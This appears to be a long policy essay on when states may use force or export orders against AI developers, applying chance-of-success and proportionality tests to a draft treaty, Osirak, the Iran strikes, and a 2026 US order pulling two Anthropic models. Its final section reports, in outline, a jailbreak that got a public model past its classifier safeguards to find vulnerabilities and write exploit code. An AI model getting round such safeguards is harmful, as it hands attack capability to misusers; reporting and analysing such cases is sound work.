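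### Whether it forbids the weak to resist

Suárez's worry about weak rulers is still the main objection to the requirement. Lang imagines a powerful state invading a small and peaceful neighbour. If the neighbour has almost no chance of winning, the requirement makes its resistance wrong, and more clearly wrong the stronger the invader is. Yet few of us would call a person immoral for fighting back against a much larger attacker, though it may be unwise. The requirement might even encourage aggressors to become too strong to resist.

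Lang replies that a war differs from a fight between two people because the small state's soldiers are under orders. Their lives matter as much as anyone's, and their government shouldn't sacrifice them for no gain. Civilians will die too, probably in larger numbers if the defence is hopeless and the invader is ruthless. He takes "reasonable" to mean "not very low", so a state with a realistic chance of success may fight.

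Another reply changes what counts as success. *Honorable Survivors* discusses Helen Frowe's case of a woman who can't stop a rape but breaks her attacker's wrist. Nearly everyone thinks she is allowed to do this. Daniel Statman's explanation is that her resistance succeeds in protecting her honour, even though it can't protect her body. Joseph Bowen objects that appeals to honour would justify too much defensive harm. Public Discourse (2023) similarly argues that Ukraine had already succeeded against Russia by surviving, and that "reasonable hope" and "success" are both unclear enough to allow a wide range of judgements.

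That flexibility is tolerable for a country under invasion but dangerous for one considering an intervention, because a government that may count self-respect as success can justify striking a laboratory even when everyone expects the strike to fail. The objection about the weak also has less force here, because a state enforcing limits on AI is usually choosing to act rather than repelling an attack. It does apply to a small country that fears a developer protected by a much larger country. But the small country would have to give up only the use of force. It could still ban the product or refuse to host the company's servers, and those measures need much less justification because they endanger so few people.

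### The comparison in symbols

The balance between acting and not acting can be written as a short formula. Let P0 be the chance of the feared harm if the state does nothing and P1 the chance if it acts. L is the size of the harm, C the costs that are certain, and E the expected cost of escalation, meaning the cost of a wider conflict multiplied by its probability. The state should act only if

(P0 − P1) × L > C + E

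Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm would kill 1,000,000 people. The state expects the action to kill 1,000 people in all, including deaths from escalation, and to lower the chance of the harm from 10 per cent to 9.8 per cent. That reduction saves 2,000 lives in expectation (0.2 per cent of 1,000,000). This is more than the 1,000 lives lost, so the action passes the test even though 98 per cent of the risk remains.

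These figures could describe either a cyber operation with a 2 per cent chance of permanently ending the project or a partial chip embargo that is certain to make the project slightly less dangerous. The formula gives both the same score. But if success means ending the danger, only the cyber operation has any chance of it, whereas if success means reducing the danger, the embargo is certain to succeed. Anyone who requires a minimum chance of success therefore has to specify first which aim they mean. The commission's phrase "halting or averting" suggests ending the danger.

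The example also conflicts with the other half of the commission's criterion, which says that the consequences of acting must not be *likely* to be worse than those of inaction. Even if the action never makes the harm more probable, it changes the outcome in only two cases in a thousand. In the other 998 it kills people and achieves nothing, so the criterion, read literally, rejects an action that the formula accepts. The literal reading can also be too lenient, since a strike with a 5 per cent chance of starting a catastrophic war isn't likely to turn out worse than inaction. The formula handles rare disasters better because it uses averages, which is a good reason to use it, but officials should also know what will probably happen.

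Hurka argues that only some benefits may count in the formula. A war can't become proportionate because it lifts an economy out of recession, and by the same reasoning a government that cripples a foreign AI company can't count the profits of its own companies. In his view, deterring others can't justify a war by itself, but it counts once there is an independent just cause. So a state couldn't attack a harmless developer just as a warning, but if it had good grounds for stopping a reckless one, it could count the caution this might encourage in others.

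He also requires the baseline to be something the nation was permitted to do, so it can't defend a destructive war by saying that it would otherwise have fought an even worse one. Suppose a government is racing a rival to build powerful AI and would slow down if the rival's project were destroyed. Part of the 10 per cent danger then comes from the government's own haste. The government can't count removing that part as a benefit of the strike, since it could slow down without attacking anyone.

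The last difficulty is the "greater than" sign, because saving more lives than the action takes may not be enough to justify it. Hurka says that most non-consequentialist moral views allow killing an innocent person only to save vastly more people, perhaps a hundred or a thousand. They relax this when the deaths are a foreseen side effect and not the aim, but harm that one causes still weighs more than harm one prevents. The encyclopedia's entry on self-defence likewise requires the good achieved to substantially exceed the harm caused when the victims have done nothing to lose their right to safety, as is true of night-shift technicians and people living near a power station. If lives taken counted five times as much as lives saved, the illustrative action would fail, with 2,000 for lives saved against 5,000 for lives taken. Nobody has a precise figure for that weight, but a two-to-one margin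 looks too small for a strike that kills bystanders.

### When the feared loss is extinction

Even the generous version of the formula rules out some actions when a million lives are at stake, but it rules out almost nothing when all eight billion are. An action that costs 1,000 lives would then pass if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in eight million. Multiplying the costs by five, or even by a hundred, rules out few additional actions, and counting people who might live in future centuries permits even more. This raises the question of whether such actions should also need some minimum chance of success, even if the formula permits them.

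One answer is that no minimum should apply when extinction is at stake. Extinction leaves no survivors to rescue and nobody to learn from the mistake, so refusing a real reduction because it is small means accepting a higher risk for everyone. Small reductions can also add up. Ten independent measures that each removed 2 per cent of the remaining danger would together remove about 18 per cent, yet officials who judged each one separately against a minimum of, say, 10 per cent would reject them all. Lazar's reasoning about wars supports this answer. He thinks military intervention fails so often that states should reserve it for crimes we would take any risk to stop, and extinction would surely be grave enough.

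The other answer is that nobody can estimate improvements this small. A government might believe that a strike would lower the chance of extinction from 10 to 9.8 per cent. If it is wrong, and the strike drives rival projects underground and makes them hurry, the chance might rise to 10.2 per cent. The formula then gives 16 million expected deaths where the government had counted 16 million lives saved. The size of the loss magnifies the mistake as much as the benefit. The political problem is that if any state may use force whenever it sees a tiny chance of preventing extinction, every state with an alarming theory may do so, including states whose theories contradict each other.

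A fixed minimum seems wrong, because its level would be arbitrary and it would block useful small steps. A better rule would require some confidence, based on the evidence, that the action reduces the danger at all, and more confidence the more harm the action does. A temporary limit on chip sales could then go ahead on a modest expected benefit, but supporters of a missile strike would have to show why it wouldn't simply scatter the project. This rule would achieve most of what defenders of a minimum want, while still counting a 2 per cent reduction in the danger as a benefit.

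### Whose estimate counts

Every number in the formula is a matter of judgement, and Article XII leaves that judgement to the government that wants to act, which is the party with the strongest motive to be optimistic. Lazar thinks states almost always overestimate what military force will achieve and overlook its side effects. He gives this as a reason to keep the legal restrictions on preventive war, and cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Gareth Evans, one of the commission's co-chairs, warned in *When is it right to fight?* (2004) that war almost always has unintended results and that leaders shouldn't start one without regard to the evidence.

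When the commission discussed evidence, it mainly considered how to establish whether atrocities were happening. It expected interested parties to produce competing "facts". Ideally a respected neutral body would report on the situation, but the Red Cross, the obvious candidate, refused the role. The commission therefore suggested relying on reports by UN agencies and others, or on a special fact-finding mission if time allowed. Such a mission could establish how many people an army had killed. But judging whether an AI project will cause a disaster requires a forecast, and even an inspector with full access to the model could only reduce the uncertainty.

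The chance that the action works is easier to check than the probability of extinction, and people can assess it without agreeing on that probability. Independent engineers could estimate how long a developer would need to replace destroyed chips, whether copies of the weights exist elsewhere, and how much spare computing power the company could rent. A sensible procedure would have people outside the government proposing the action answer these questions in writing before it starts, in secret if necessary, and state what would change their minds.

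A government should probably be excused for not knowing facts it couldn't have found out, but not for missing facts it chose not to look for. If perfect knowledge were required, nobody could ever act. Similarly, in the ethics of self-defence, a victim needn't use an escape route that she has no reason to know about.

Time pressure changes what is reasonable. In another invented example, a project has an even chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it has a 20 per cent chance of killing a million people, and otherwise it kills no one. A strike would remove 60 per cent of the danger at an expected cost of 50,000 lives. Striking now would save an expected 60,000 lives, for a net gain of 10,000. Waiting a month for an inspection that settles whether the project is dangerous is better, provided that nothing happens meanwhile and the strike would still work. If the inspectors clear the project,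 nobody strikes. If they find it dangerous, the strike has an expected net gain of 70,000 lives. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average gain from waiting is 35,000.

But if the developer will copy the weights abroad within the month, a later strike would achieve little, so the government does better to strike now on the weaker evidence it has. With these numbers, it should wait if there is more than about a 29 per cent chance that a strike would still be effective at the end of the month.

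A closing window can therefore justify acting on less evidence, but it does not make the evidence stronger or the strike more likely to work. There is little time to refute a claim that the window is closing, so governments should have to explain which option they would lose, when, and whether a milder step could preserve it. For example, asking the host state to disconnect the site from outside networks during the inspection might prevent the copying and keep both options open.

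### The judgement beforehand and the verdict afterwards

Officials have to decide on the estimates they have, so the outcome may be a poor guide to whether they decided well. In the first illustration, the disaster fails to happen 90 per cent of the time without the action and 90.2 per cent of the time with it. A government that acted and saw no disaster would be tempted to claim the credit, but it would almost always be wrong. Hurka observes that even after a war is over, anyone judging its proportionality has to compare it with events that never happened, and can only estimate those roughly.

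If a state bombs a data centre on reasonable evidence and the project turns out to have been harmless, its leaders may deserve no blame. But on the usual view of harm done to innocent people for a greater good, the state still owes compensation for the innocent people it killed. Article XII's review after the event could do more if it examined both the quality of the original estimate and the damage to be repaired.

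Governments have to reassess the prospects of success during a long operation. In *Ending Wars*, Moellendorf treats the decision to continue a war as a moral question separate from the decision to begin it. He examines whether the costs leaders may accept should change when the war's costs differ from what they reasonably expected. A chip embargo might start with good prospects and lose them once smugglers find new routes. The government should then estimate again what further months would achieve, disregarding what it has already spent because that can't be recovered.

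### The great-power exemption

The commission wrote that its requirement, applied on purely utilitarian grounds, would probably rule out military action against any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, even if every other condition were met. It found it hard to imagine that such action would avoid a major conflict or achieve its original objective. It said the same of action against other major powers.

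In the formula, the first of these reasons makes E very large and the second makes the difference between P0 and P1 small. If the project in the original illustration were in a nuclear-armed state, and a strike carried, say, a 1 per cent chance of a war that would kill 100 million people, E would be a million expected lives. Even a strike that was certain to remove the whole 10 per cent danger would save only 100,000, a tenth of that number, so it would fail the requirement. The same strike on a small state without nuclear allies might pass.

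If the commission is right, foreign governments would not be justified in using force against the leading American and Chinese developers, whose models are the most likely to be dangerous, while a minor laboratory in a weak country has no such protection. This is the charge of double standards, and it resembles Lang's complaint about the invader who is too strong to resist. The rule could also give a company that feared foreign enforcement a reason to move to a great power, and a small state with a data centre a reason to look for a nuclear-armed protector.

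The commission answers that being unable to intervene in every justified case is no reason to intervene in none. This is convincing for atrocities, because if outside forces stop a massacre in one country, the people they save stay saved whatever a great power does to its own population. The answer is weaker for AI when the feared harm would reach everyone. Suppose the chance of such harm is 10 per cent, and projects in the two leading countries account for 9.5 percentage points of it. Stopping every other project in the world would only reduce the chance to 9.5 per cent. Exempting those two countries is then unfair and also makes action against the others less likely to succeed. The commission's answer is still convincing for more local dangers, such as a laboratory whose model is helping one criminal group.

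Unequal treatment can also make later actions harder. In its 2004 report for the United Nations, the panel said that the Security Council had not always been equitable and had responded inconsistently to atrocities, which "gravely damaged its credibility". If the Council authorised strikes on small countries' data centres while its own members trained larger models, it would face the same criticism, and states might refuse to help it trace chips or inspect sites.

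The risk of extinction complicates the commission's inference, which concerned harms within one country that a great-power war would exceed. If all eight billion lives are at stake, a strike that lowered the danger by 0.2 percentage points would save 16 million expected lives, against one million expected to be lost from the risk of war, and the formula would allow it. Supporters of force against a leading developer would have to rely on this reasoning, which requires a confident estimate that the strike would lower the danger at all. Striking a great power would probably end its cooperation on AI safety and give its government a reason to rebuild faster and in secret. The commission's doubt about achieving the original objective therefore fully applies. Its conclusion still looks right, though because of the lack of evidence that a strike would reduce the danger, and not because of the arithmetic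 alone.

The exemption covers only military action. The commission pointed out that other kinds of pressure, including sanctions, can still be used against major powers, and gave the pressure on Indonesia over East Timor as an example. For AI, foreign states can still use market bans, fines and export controls at much lower risk. The most important remaining option is enforcement by the home government, which can give orders to its own companies without risking a war. The MIRI draft depends on Washington and Beijing doing this. If either broke the agreement, the other members would have a right to strike that they could not sensibly use.

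## What counts as success and how it is measured

A government has to judge whether an action is likely to succeed before taking it, and someone has to assess afterwards what it achieved. Officials often announce that an action "worked" without saying what they mean. They may mean that it hit its target, that the developer's activity stopped, that it prevented the harm, or that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

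### Four results

An action has hit its target if the police took the servers or the missile destroyed the building, and a photograph can often confirm that within a day. It is harder to tell whether the activity has stopped, because the developer may be training or running the same system somewhere else. An action has averted a harm only if the harm would have happened without it and now won't, or will be smaller. To show that the action did more good than harm, someone also has to compare the harm it averted with the deaths, the spending and the damage to relations between states that it caused.

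Suppose extortionists use a company's model to write malware that locks hospitals out of their computers. Police seize all 400 of the company's servers and the service goes offline, so the police have met their target. But a former employee had copied the model's weights a month earlier, and he is now in another country, renting the model to the same extortionists. The hospitals suffer as many attacks as before.

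Enforcement can also avert the harm without hitting its target. For example, the police might raid the wrong building but frighten the owners into closing the company and deleting every copy of the model. Early claims of success still tend to be about hitting the target, because evidence of that arrives before evidence that the harm was averted.

Stopping an activity might also fail to avert harm if AI systems can be wronged, because shutting them down might itself wrong them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that future AI systems might merit moral consideration, and that developers could then wrong them by deceiving, brainwashing or destroying them. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* adds that such systems would deserve legal protection from abuse. If these claims are right, a state might one day raid a developer to protect AI systems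 from mistreatment. Cutting the power would end the mistreatment, but it might also wrongfully destroy the systems, in which case the raid would hardly have protected them. The answer might depend largely on whether the authorities kept the weights and memories so that the systems could run again.

### What a verdict needs

The police in the hospital example should have said before the raid that they wanted fewer attacks on hospitals. If they name an aim only afterwards, they can count whatever they achieved, such as seizing 400 servers, as success. A vague aim such as "sending a message" is no better, because no outcome would show that the raid had failed.

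Investigators also need a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the raid. Suppose attacks on hospitals fell from 100 a month before the raid to 60 afterwards. If they would have fallen to 70 anyway because hospitals were already repairing their software, the raid prevented 10 attacks a month, not 40. Nobody can observe the baseline, so investigators might estimate it from the earlier trend or from countries where extortionists never used the model. Two honest investigators could easily reach different figures.

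Displacement changes the result again. If the gang replaced those 10 attacks with eight on clinics abroad, the raid prevented two attacks worldwide. Researchers have measured this kind of displacement after police took down criminal computer networks. A full account would include other side effects. The company's honest customers lost a service, and other developers may have become more careful with their weights, or just more secretive.

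People outside the enforcing body should check the forecast beforehand and assess the result afterward. But they need access to the evidence, and often only the police or the company can provide it.

The result also depends on when the government measures it. A month after the raid, the gang may still be looking for another model, but after a year it may have found a better one. If the government fixes the date in advance, it can't choose the one that makes the figures look best.

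### Why the absence of a disaster proves little

Hospitals suffer attacks every month, so a change in the number is informative. A catastrophe that has never happened offers no such series. Suppose it had a 10 per cent chance of happening, and officials think it equally likely that their action removed the danger completely or that it changed nothing. No catastrophe follows. If the action worked, that outcome was certain, and if the action did nothing, it was still 90 per cent likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action worked is now

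0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.526

The officials have moved only from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent, so they have learned very little. They would have learned much more from a catastrophe, which would have proved that the action had not removed the danger.

When a harm is rare, assessors therefore have to look at the steps that lead to it. For a dangerous training run, they can check whether the developer still has its chips, staff and saved weights, and how far the work has progressed. They most often summarize this evidence as an estimate of delay.

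### Gross and net delay

Gross delay is the time a target would need to redo the destroyed work at its old pace. Net delay is how much later the target finishes than it would have without the attack. The two differ when the target changes its pace in response.

Suppose a project needs 60 more months of work, and an attack destroys 18 months of progress, leaving 78. If the developer continues at the same pace, it finishes 18 months late, and the gross and net delay are both 18 months. But suppose the attack convinces the developer's government that the project is vital, and the government doubles the effort. If that doubles the speed, the remaining work takes 39 months, and the project finishes 21 months earlier than it would have without the attack. The gross delay is still 18 months, but the net delay is minus 21.

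Let R be the work remaining before the attack and D the work destroyed, both in months at the old pace, and let s be the new speed as a multiple of the old one. Then

net delay = (R + D) / s − R

The attack gains time only if s is less than 1 + D/R. In this example the limit is 1.3, so any speed-up of more than 30 per cent makes the attack counterproductive.

| Work remaining (months) | Work destroyed (months) | Speed afterwards | Time to finish (months) | Net delay (months) |
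|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 | unchanged | 78 | 18 |
| 60 | 18 | 1.3 times | 60 | 0 |
| 60 | 18 | doubled | 39 | −21 |
| 6 | 18 | doubled | 12 | 6 |

Whether an attack is judged a success can depend on when it is assessed. Even at double speed, the project in the example is behind its original schedule for the first 18 months after the attack, and ahead of it after that. An assessor who reported after a year would find a real delay and might recommend more attacks like it.

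The bottom row seems to favour attacking late, when little work remains and the target has less time to benefit from a faster pace. This may be right for a factory but is less promising for software, because a nearly finished model has saved copies of its weights, and an attack that leaves one copy intact may destroy very little work.

The assumption that doubling the effort doubles the speed overestimates how fast the target can recover. Extra money doesn't immediately produce experienced engineers, and a developer may be unable to buy more chips at any price. Some targets give up, and then the net delay has no limit. How a target is likely to respond depends on people and politics, so an engineer who has measured the physical damage can estimate the gross delay but not the net delay.

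### Osirak

Iraq is the best-studied case of a target speeding up its weapons program after an attack. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Defenders of the raid argue that it substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it went to war with an American-led coalition ten years later.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on several new Iraqi sources, found that the attack on Osirak forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

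In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the same year, she writes that Iraq wanted Osirak to give its engineers the experience they would need if it ever acquired a larger reactor outside international inspection, and did not intend to use Osirak to make plutonium for weapons. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein responded to the attack by committing to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha. By 1987 the programme had begun work on turning fissile material into bombs. The article draws on the political scientist Scott Silverstone, who calls this pattern the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds as a military operation but makes the attacker less safe in the long run.

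Most of the disagreement is about what Iraq would have done without the raid. If Iraq was going to build a bomb anyway, the raid helped by taking away a training ground and pushing it on to a slower route. If Iraq had only a vague interest, the raid helped to create the danger it was supposed to remove. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence favours the second account. Inspectors were watching the reactor, and foreign suppliers could have cut off its fuel if Iraq had diverted plutonium. But a government that wants experience for an uninspected reactor still poses some danger, and nobody can know what Saddam would have done if he had been left alone for ten years.

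The tenfold increase in resources shows why assessors shouldn't equate effort with speed. If the pace had also increased tenfold, Iraq would have had a bomb well before 1991, but the slower technical route and waste used up much of the money. This supports the raid's defenders to some extent, but their case also depends on luck, because the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme. Israeli planners in 1981 couldn't have counted on Saddam giving a coalition a reason to bomb Tuwaitha again. On balance the raid probably increased the long-term risk, though an assessor who saw the ruined reactor in 1982 would have had little reason to think so.

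Braut-Hegghammer cautiously generalises that states that have barely started may give up after an attack, because rebuilding looks too expensive and suppliers are hard to find. States that have mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and their scientists and officials have more reason to continue. She had few cases to work with, counting arguably three discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure: the Allied sabotage of a Norwegian heavy water plant in 1942–43, Osirak, and Israel's bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. If this pattern carries over to AI, an attack is less likely to stop a leading developer, which resembles the advanced states more than the beginners because its engineers already know how to build the system.

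### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The main targets were plants that enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. According to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters story in The Straits Times, the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. However, estimates of how long the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ widely.

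The New Republic's *Trump’s Iran War Is a Bigger Bust Than We Knew* recounts that the Trump administration at first claimed the strikes had set Iran back several years. The White House still says that they "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, an agency report from October 2026, says that the administration has offered little evidence for such claims.

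US intelligence agencies reached a much lower figure. Before the strikes they thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards in about nine months to a year, which is a delay of six months between the midpoints. Several agencies had studied the programme independently and broadly agreed, but the public has these numbers only from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026), an Israeli opinion column written after a second round of war, put the delay at three to five years but accepted that the uranium was still there.

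These estimates may conflict less than they appear to. The agencies estimated how long Iran would need to make one bomb, which requires only some of its existing uranium, a little more enrichment and a working design. Replacing a whole enrichment industry would take far longer, so an estimate of years could be reasonable if it referred to the industry. The time to a first bomb is more relevant, because the strikes were supposed to prevent Iran from making one.

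That figure changed so little because the strikes didn't remove the material. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent needed for weapons. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this estimate is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and is not a current count. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, thinks the material would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and believes that about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told Reuters that as far as he knew Iran still had all of it, probably too deep for American bombs to reach. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports experts giving the same warning more than a year after the strikes.

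The delay could be longer than the agencies think. David Albright, a former UN inspector, argues that Israel's killing of leading scientists has made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has said that the damage to Iran's air defences also reduces the threat, since Iran could no longer protect its sites if it rushed to build a weapon. Both arguments are plausible, but neither man has estimated how many months of delay these effects would add.

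On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* reports that President Trump gave Iran's nuclear ambitions as a major reason, while still insisting that the 2025 strikes had obliterated the programme. The intelligence estimate had not changed after two months of fighting. American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, and few nuclear targets remained that aircraft could destroy easily and safely.

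The strikes appear to have stopped enrichment at the bombed plants, at least for now. The best evidence came in October 2026, when Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 his agency had not identified any work to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, had said much the same about enrichment in written testimony earlier that year.

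But Grossi could speak only about what his agency can detect without entering the sites. By mid-November Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station in September. The biggest gap is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to see it the next day, when the bombing started. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

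The strikes therefore made their own effect harder to measure. Grossi said on 18 November that the IAEA had lost continuous track of Iran's uranium about 18 months earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. An Iranian deputy foreign minister had just ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and the United States met Iran's conditions. As a result, nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much of the delay remains, though none of this proves that Iran has diverted any uranium.

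The net delay also depends on what Iran wants. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA think Iran halted its effort to design a warhead in 2003, although Israel and some experts believe it secretly kept important parts. If the agencies are right, Iran might never have built a bomb even without the strikes, and the situation resembles Iraq's in 1981. The opening attacks of 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Jerusalem Post reports in *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* that US agencies believe his son and successor, Mojtaba, is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was.

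Comparing what the June 2025 strikes achieved with the money spent and lives lost depends on which later events are counted. The New Republic reported that the 2026 war had cost the United States at least $25 billion and killed thousands of people in its first nine weeks. Any of this counts against the strikes only if they made that war more likely. The comparison should also include what diplomacy might have achieved. Iran accepted limits on its uranium in a 2015 deal with the United States and other powers, and in 2018 it had less than one bomb's worth. It built up its large stockpile after Trump withdrew from the deal. Nobody knows whether Iran would have accepted new limits in 2025, but leaving out that possibility biases the comparison in favor of the strikes.

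### When Article XII would let an action end

The MIRI draft treaty would need to settle such questions for attacks on AI projects. Article XII requires a public statement, which would give the aim against which to judge an attack. But the acting member may delay the statement until "security permits", and by then it may know what it has hit and could state an aim that fits the result. The article doesn't require a baseline, an estimate of delay or a date for judging the result.

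Scher and colleagues say that the action must end as soon as any of three things happens. The first is that the coalition certifies that the relevant activities have stopped. The second is that someone verifies that the target has surrendered its chip clusters or other equipment for building ASI, or that the equipment no longer exists. The third is that the acting member tells the coalition's technical body that, in the member's own judgement, the threat has abated.

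The coalition's certificate measures whether the activity stopped. It is the most useful of these tests if inspectors check whether the activity moved elsewhere, and not just the site named in the member's statement. But inspectors may not get access. A member state must admit them within 24 hours once the treaty's Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection. A country that never signed has no such duty, and after an air strike it may be as unwilling to cooperate as Iran is.

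Verified surrender or destruction mostly measures whether the action achieved its immediate aim. It is strong evidence of success if the developer had no other chips and no way to rent any. In the hospital example, the police would have passed this test on the day of the raid, even though the stolen model was already running abroad. The draft says verification might include safeguards against further restricted research. Requiring them would make the test a more direct measure of whether the harm was prevented.

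The acting member's own finding is the closest to a measure of whether the action averted the harm, because it concerns the threat and not the equipment. But the member can make that finding without evidence or anyone else's agreement. A government that has just bombed another country has a strong incentive to announce that the danger has passed, either to justify the bombing or to get out of an expensive campaign. Other members might then monitor the target less closely. Braut-Hegghammer warns that preventive attacks can create this false sense of security while driving the programme underground. The American claims about Iran show how unreliable such a finding may be. The US government declared Iran's facilities obliterated, then went back to war eight months later, partly over the same programme.

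The draft also contradicts itself on this point. Under an earlier paragraph of Article XII, action will end when the coalition verifies that the threat no longer exists, which leaves no obvious role for the member's own finding. The version on If Anyone Builds It has the same conflict. It also assigns verification to an "AIAI" in one paragraph and an "ISIA" in another, so the conflict is probably a drafting error.

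It is reasonable to let a member stop on its own judgement, because a treaty that obliged a government to keep bombing until a committee certified that the threat had gone would be much worse. The mistake is to treat the decision to stop as a finding that the threat has gone. The Executive Council's later review wouldn't correct this, because a strike can be necessary, proportionate and properly targeted on the evidence available beforehand and still achieve nothing. A better rule would let the acting member stop whenever it chose but keep the case open until inspectors from outside that government had accounted for the chips, the model weights and the people. If the inspectors couldn't get in, the coalition would record the result as unknown.

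## Orders to withdraw, block or delete a model

Anyone with an account can check whether a company has obeyed an order to withdraw an AI model, which makes such orders easier to assess than air strikes. It is still difficult to tell whether an order made anyone safer. The US order of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline within five hours, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it prevented any cyberattacks.

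### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The company says this version can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 went to the general public with stronger safeguards, the most important of which are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round such safeguards.

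US officials were uneasy before Fable came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of those additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly already pushing for emergency export controls. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

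The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable, and on 11 June its chief executive Andy Jassy described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that officials phoned at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who required it to have a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and warned of criminal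 and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

On 26 June Lutnick partly restored access, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies and to let its foreign employees use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable became available again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the department kept the right to reimpose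 the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, and a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation is a strange basis for excluding Canadians and Germans, and Lutnick didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

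The larger legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model, since the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answers leave. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the department explained in 2016 that being able to access technology is not enough to make it a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

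The government could reply that people can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules already exclude a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs doesn't count as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

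Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a stronger argument for the government. A model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, say, software for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking certain answers, but to block all of them the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law didn't cover such access.

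Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible before the letter was published. Now that it is public, the sceptics seem to have the better case, but no court is known to have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so there was probably little left for an injunction to stop.

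### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In its first statement, Anthropic described these as minor and previously known, and compared the technique to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended, adds that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which makes the officials' alarm easier to understand.

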